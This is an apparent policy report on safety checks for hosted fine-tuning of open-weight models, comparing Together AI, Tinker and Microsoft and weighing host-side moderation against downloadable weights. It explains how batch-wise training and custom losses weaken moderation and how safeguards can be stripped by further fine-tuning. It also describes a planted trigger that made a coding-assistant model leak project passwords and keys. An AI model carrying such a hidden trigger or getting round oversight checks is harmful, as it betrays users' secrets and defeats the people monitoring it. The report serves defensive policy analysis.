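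Together AI also lets any customer switch on zero data retention in the account settings, whereas OpenAI requires approval and does not offer it for fine-tuning. The option suits firms with confidential data, but it leaves Together AI little to examine if it later suspects abuse.

All of this comes from what the hosts have written, and outsiders know very little about what they do in practice. Researchers have repeatedly tested OpenAI's service by uploading harmful data, but no one appears to have published such a test of Together AI or Tinker. The hosts' terms may discourage these tests, since both forbid customers to benchmark the service and Together AI also forbids testing it for vulnerabilities without permission.

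### Tinker and the customer's own training program

Tinker gives customers more control over training than the other services in the table. It opened as a private beta in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That December, Thinking Machines Lab announced that anyone could sign up without a waiting list (*Tinker*). A year after launch, Tinker supported models with 4 billion to a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

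The customer's program runs on the customer's own computer and controls training through four functions, which compute gradients on the examples it sends, update the weights, generate text from the model, and save a copy of the model. The program can call these functions in any order and any number of times. This makes each of the usual safeguards harder to apply.

Data moderation normally compares the number of flagged examples with the size of the file. On Tinker, the host sees only small batches as they arrive. If a program sends eight examples at a time and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about one harmless batch in 13 will contain a flag. One flag is 12.5% of the batch, so a 2% limit per batch would soon block honest customers. The host would have to track the share of flagged examples across each training run, and probably across each account, since a customer can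 split one dataset over several runs.

A host also learns less from the text of the training examples when customers can use custom loss functions. Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, which includes *LoRA Primer*, covers both custom and built-in loss functions. The loss function determines what counts as an improvement, so a host that reads only the examples can't be sure what the training rewards. The scoring rules in reinforcement fine-tuning raise the same problem.

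There is no obvious time for a pre-deployment test either, because the program can query the model between any two updates. The host could test a copy whenever the customer saves or downloads one. It could also run a classifier on all the model's outputs, since the model runs on the host's machines until the customer downloads a copy.

Tinker lets administrators at large customers restrict data and training to members of a project and read a log of what people did. Like Microsoft's user roles, these controls restrain a company's employees but not the company itself.

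Researchers want the same freedom that makes Tinker hard to police. Early users included Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, according to SiliconANGLE. Safety researchers often train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, as the work on emergent misalignment required. A host that rejected every harmful dataset would also block this research.

### What changes when the customer has the weights

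Whether customers can download their tuned models matters more than the other differences between hosts. Suppose a provider discovers in June that a model someone tuned in January is writing scam emails. A closed vendor can stop the model by shutting the account, but a customer who has downloaded the model can keep running it after the host shuts their account.

Every safeguard that acts after training depends on the model running on the host's machines. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that publishes guidance for AI developers, says closed providers can monitor and moderate use more directly, which can let them respond faster to misuse, while many open models can run on fairly cheap hardware where nobody may be watching. It adds that closed models can also be misused, partly because some customers can fine-tune them.

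Together AI lets customers download a fine-tuned model in two forms. The merged version combines the base model and the adapter into one standalone set of weights. The adapter alone is much smaller but works only with its base model. This would protect the provider of a closed model, since a stolen adapter is of little use without the base model, but anyone can download the base of an open-weight model, so it offers no protection there. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, counts this open access as an advantage because customers can share their adapters freely and others can reproduce their results.

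Customers can also download copies saved partway through training, which puts those copies beyond the reach of any later test.

Thinking Machines Lab gives most departing customers 30 days to export their content and weights, but not those it expels for breaking the rules. This exclusion penalises customers whose only copy of their model is on Tinker, but doesn't affect those who have already downloaded it.

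Microsoft does not let customers download tuned catalogue models, so its filter and bans remain effective for those models. But if the base model's weights are public, a customer who loses access still has the training file and can repeat the training elsewhere.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can restrict their use only by contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) governs the weights of the company's own models, including versions that other people have modified. It forbids removing a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content. Like OpenAI's similar rule, it does not cover accidental damage to safeguards, and it may not cover a researcher who removes them for a lawful experiment. The company can act on a breach only if it learns of one, and it cannot see what a downloaded model writes.

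Many developers publish a model card, which describes what a model is for and which uses fall outside its purpose. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences seldom refer to them.

### What companies must check for themselves

A company that runs a downloaded model takes on duties that the provider would otherwise handle. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, lists among these duties monitoring use, safeguarding against inappropriate content, controlling access, and complying with privacy law. But the company can keep its prompts and data on its own systems.

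In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on the risks of open-weight models, which Microsoft announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance sorts the risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias, and divides these into 30 more specific types. It treats the risk as dependent on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not as inherent in open weights. However, once an organisation holds the weights, safeguards run by a provider are "no longer universally enforceable".

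The guidance advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A publisher can cryptographically sign a model file, which lets the recipient confirm that it matches the one the publisher released. If a model has no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk.

This order is used because a tampered model can behave perfectly in tests. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a trigger in a small open model. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model disclosed the project's passwords and keys. Conditional misbehaviour is hard for a provider to find for the same reason, but a company that downloads a model may also have no training file to examine.

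Fine-tuning complicates the advice because it produces weights that the original publisher never signed. The retailer could get around part of this by downloading the adapter instead of the merged model. It could then check the base model against the publisher's signature and would need to trust the host only for the adapter. A valid signature shows only that nobody altered the file after the publisher signed it, so the publisher may still have released an unsafe model.

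Microsoft and Nvidia also warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks. The retailer might compress its assistant to run on cheaper machines, see that it still answers questions about dishwashers correctly, and not notice that its protections are weaker. It would need to repeat its safety tests after each such step. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), Nvidia and its partners released an open set of tests for this purpose called Model Risk Bench, although some of the risks had no public test when it came out.

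A company can also train the model to be safer. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose network has no outside connection. No provider filters the analyst's exchanges with the model, so the model itself has to distinguish a request to summarise reports of a chemical accident from a request for help causing one.

Scale AI, which sells this kind of training, tested it on one of Nvidia's open models using 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that look similar. When the model reasoned before answering, training lowered its risk score on the dangerous prompts from 25.8 to 15.3 and raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 8% to 12.5%. When the model answered without reasoning first, training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which was still higher than the untrained model's score with reasoning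 on. A company that turns reasoning off to save money should test the model in that mode.

Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning does not hold up well against someone who keeps fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences designed for this purpose to four open-weight models, and all 72 defended training runs left the model more harmful than it was at the start.

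### Is a check at the host worth having?

People disagree about whether hosts of open-weight models should apply the same safeguards as closed vendors. Anyone can download the same base model and train it without the host, so rejecting a harmful training file may only send its owner elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, states that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. ProjectDiscovery built its tampered model with a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. An abuser may not need to train anything, because people already share modified models that may lack the original safeguards.

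*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to bring out the worst they could do. The company judged that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. A developer that reasons this way is relying on the limits of the model's abilities rather than on later checks by a host. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

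The argument for checks by hosts starts from the difficulty of training a model without one. According to Thinking Machines Lab, when its Tinker service launched, customising a model meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding chips, setting up software and repairing failed runs. The company sells a hosted alternative, so it has a reason to emphasise these difficulties. Its training recipes now include instructions for coding agents as well as people, and such agents could also help an abuser set up training without a host.

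Nobody seems to have measured how much money or skill a host saves an abuser, but a few figures give a rough idea. Scale AI used 27 chip-hours, at a cost of about $186, to train an Nvidia model with 74 billion weights to refuse requests to profile people. Training a model of that size to behave worse need not cost more, so money is hardly an obstacle at that size.

The largest open models are harder to fine-tune without a host. A trillion weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, more than 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. Renting 13 at $7 an hour each would cost about $90 an hour. Training would need still more memory, and someone would have to make the chips work together. Hosting removes these obstacles, which are greatest for the most capable open models, so checks by the host matter most for those models.

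Downloaded weights are also less useful when the model is large. Someone who tunes a trillion-weight model needs many chips to run it, and may prefer to leave it with the host, where a ban would cut off their access. But they could also move it to another host. Together AI, for example, accepts weights that customers have trained elsewhere, so a host that relied on checking training data would miss those models.

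A single host can therefore do little if the people it rejects can go to another host that runs no check. Suppose 100 people want to tune a model for fraud, and 60 can do it themselves while 40 need a host (invented figures). If every host ran a check that caught half of those 40, it would stop 20 people. If one host ran no check and those 20 found it, the other hosts' checks would only delay them. The 20 would still leave behind rejected files, payments and account details, which an investigator might use later.

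Hosted fine-tuning is a much stronger control before a model's weights are public, because an abuser whom the host turns away cannot tune the model elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab proposes it as one stage in releasing a powerful model, alongside monitored access and vetting of people who work on defences. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, so the company wants each stage to widen access only when the evidence supports it.

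A safety check helps honest customers even if every abuser can avoid it. A retailer would want to know if tuning on its ordinary data had made its model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so it would have no reason to avoid the check. OpenAI's test of a tuned model takes only minutes. Hosts of open-weight models could run a similar test by default before deployment or download, and let customers decline it. Abusers would decline, as would some safety researchers, but hosts would have a record of who downloaded an untested model.
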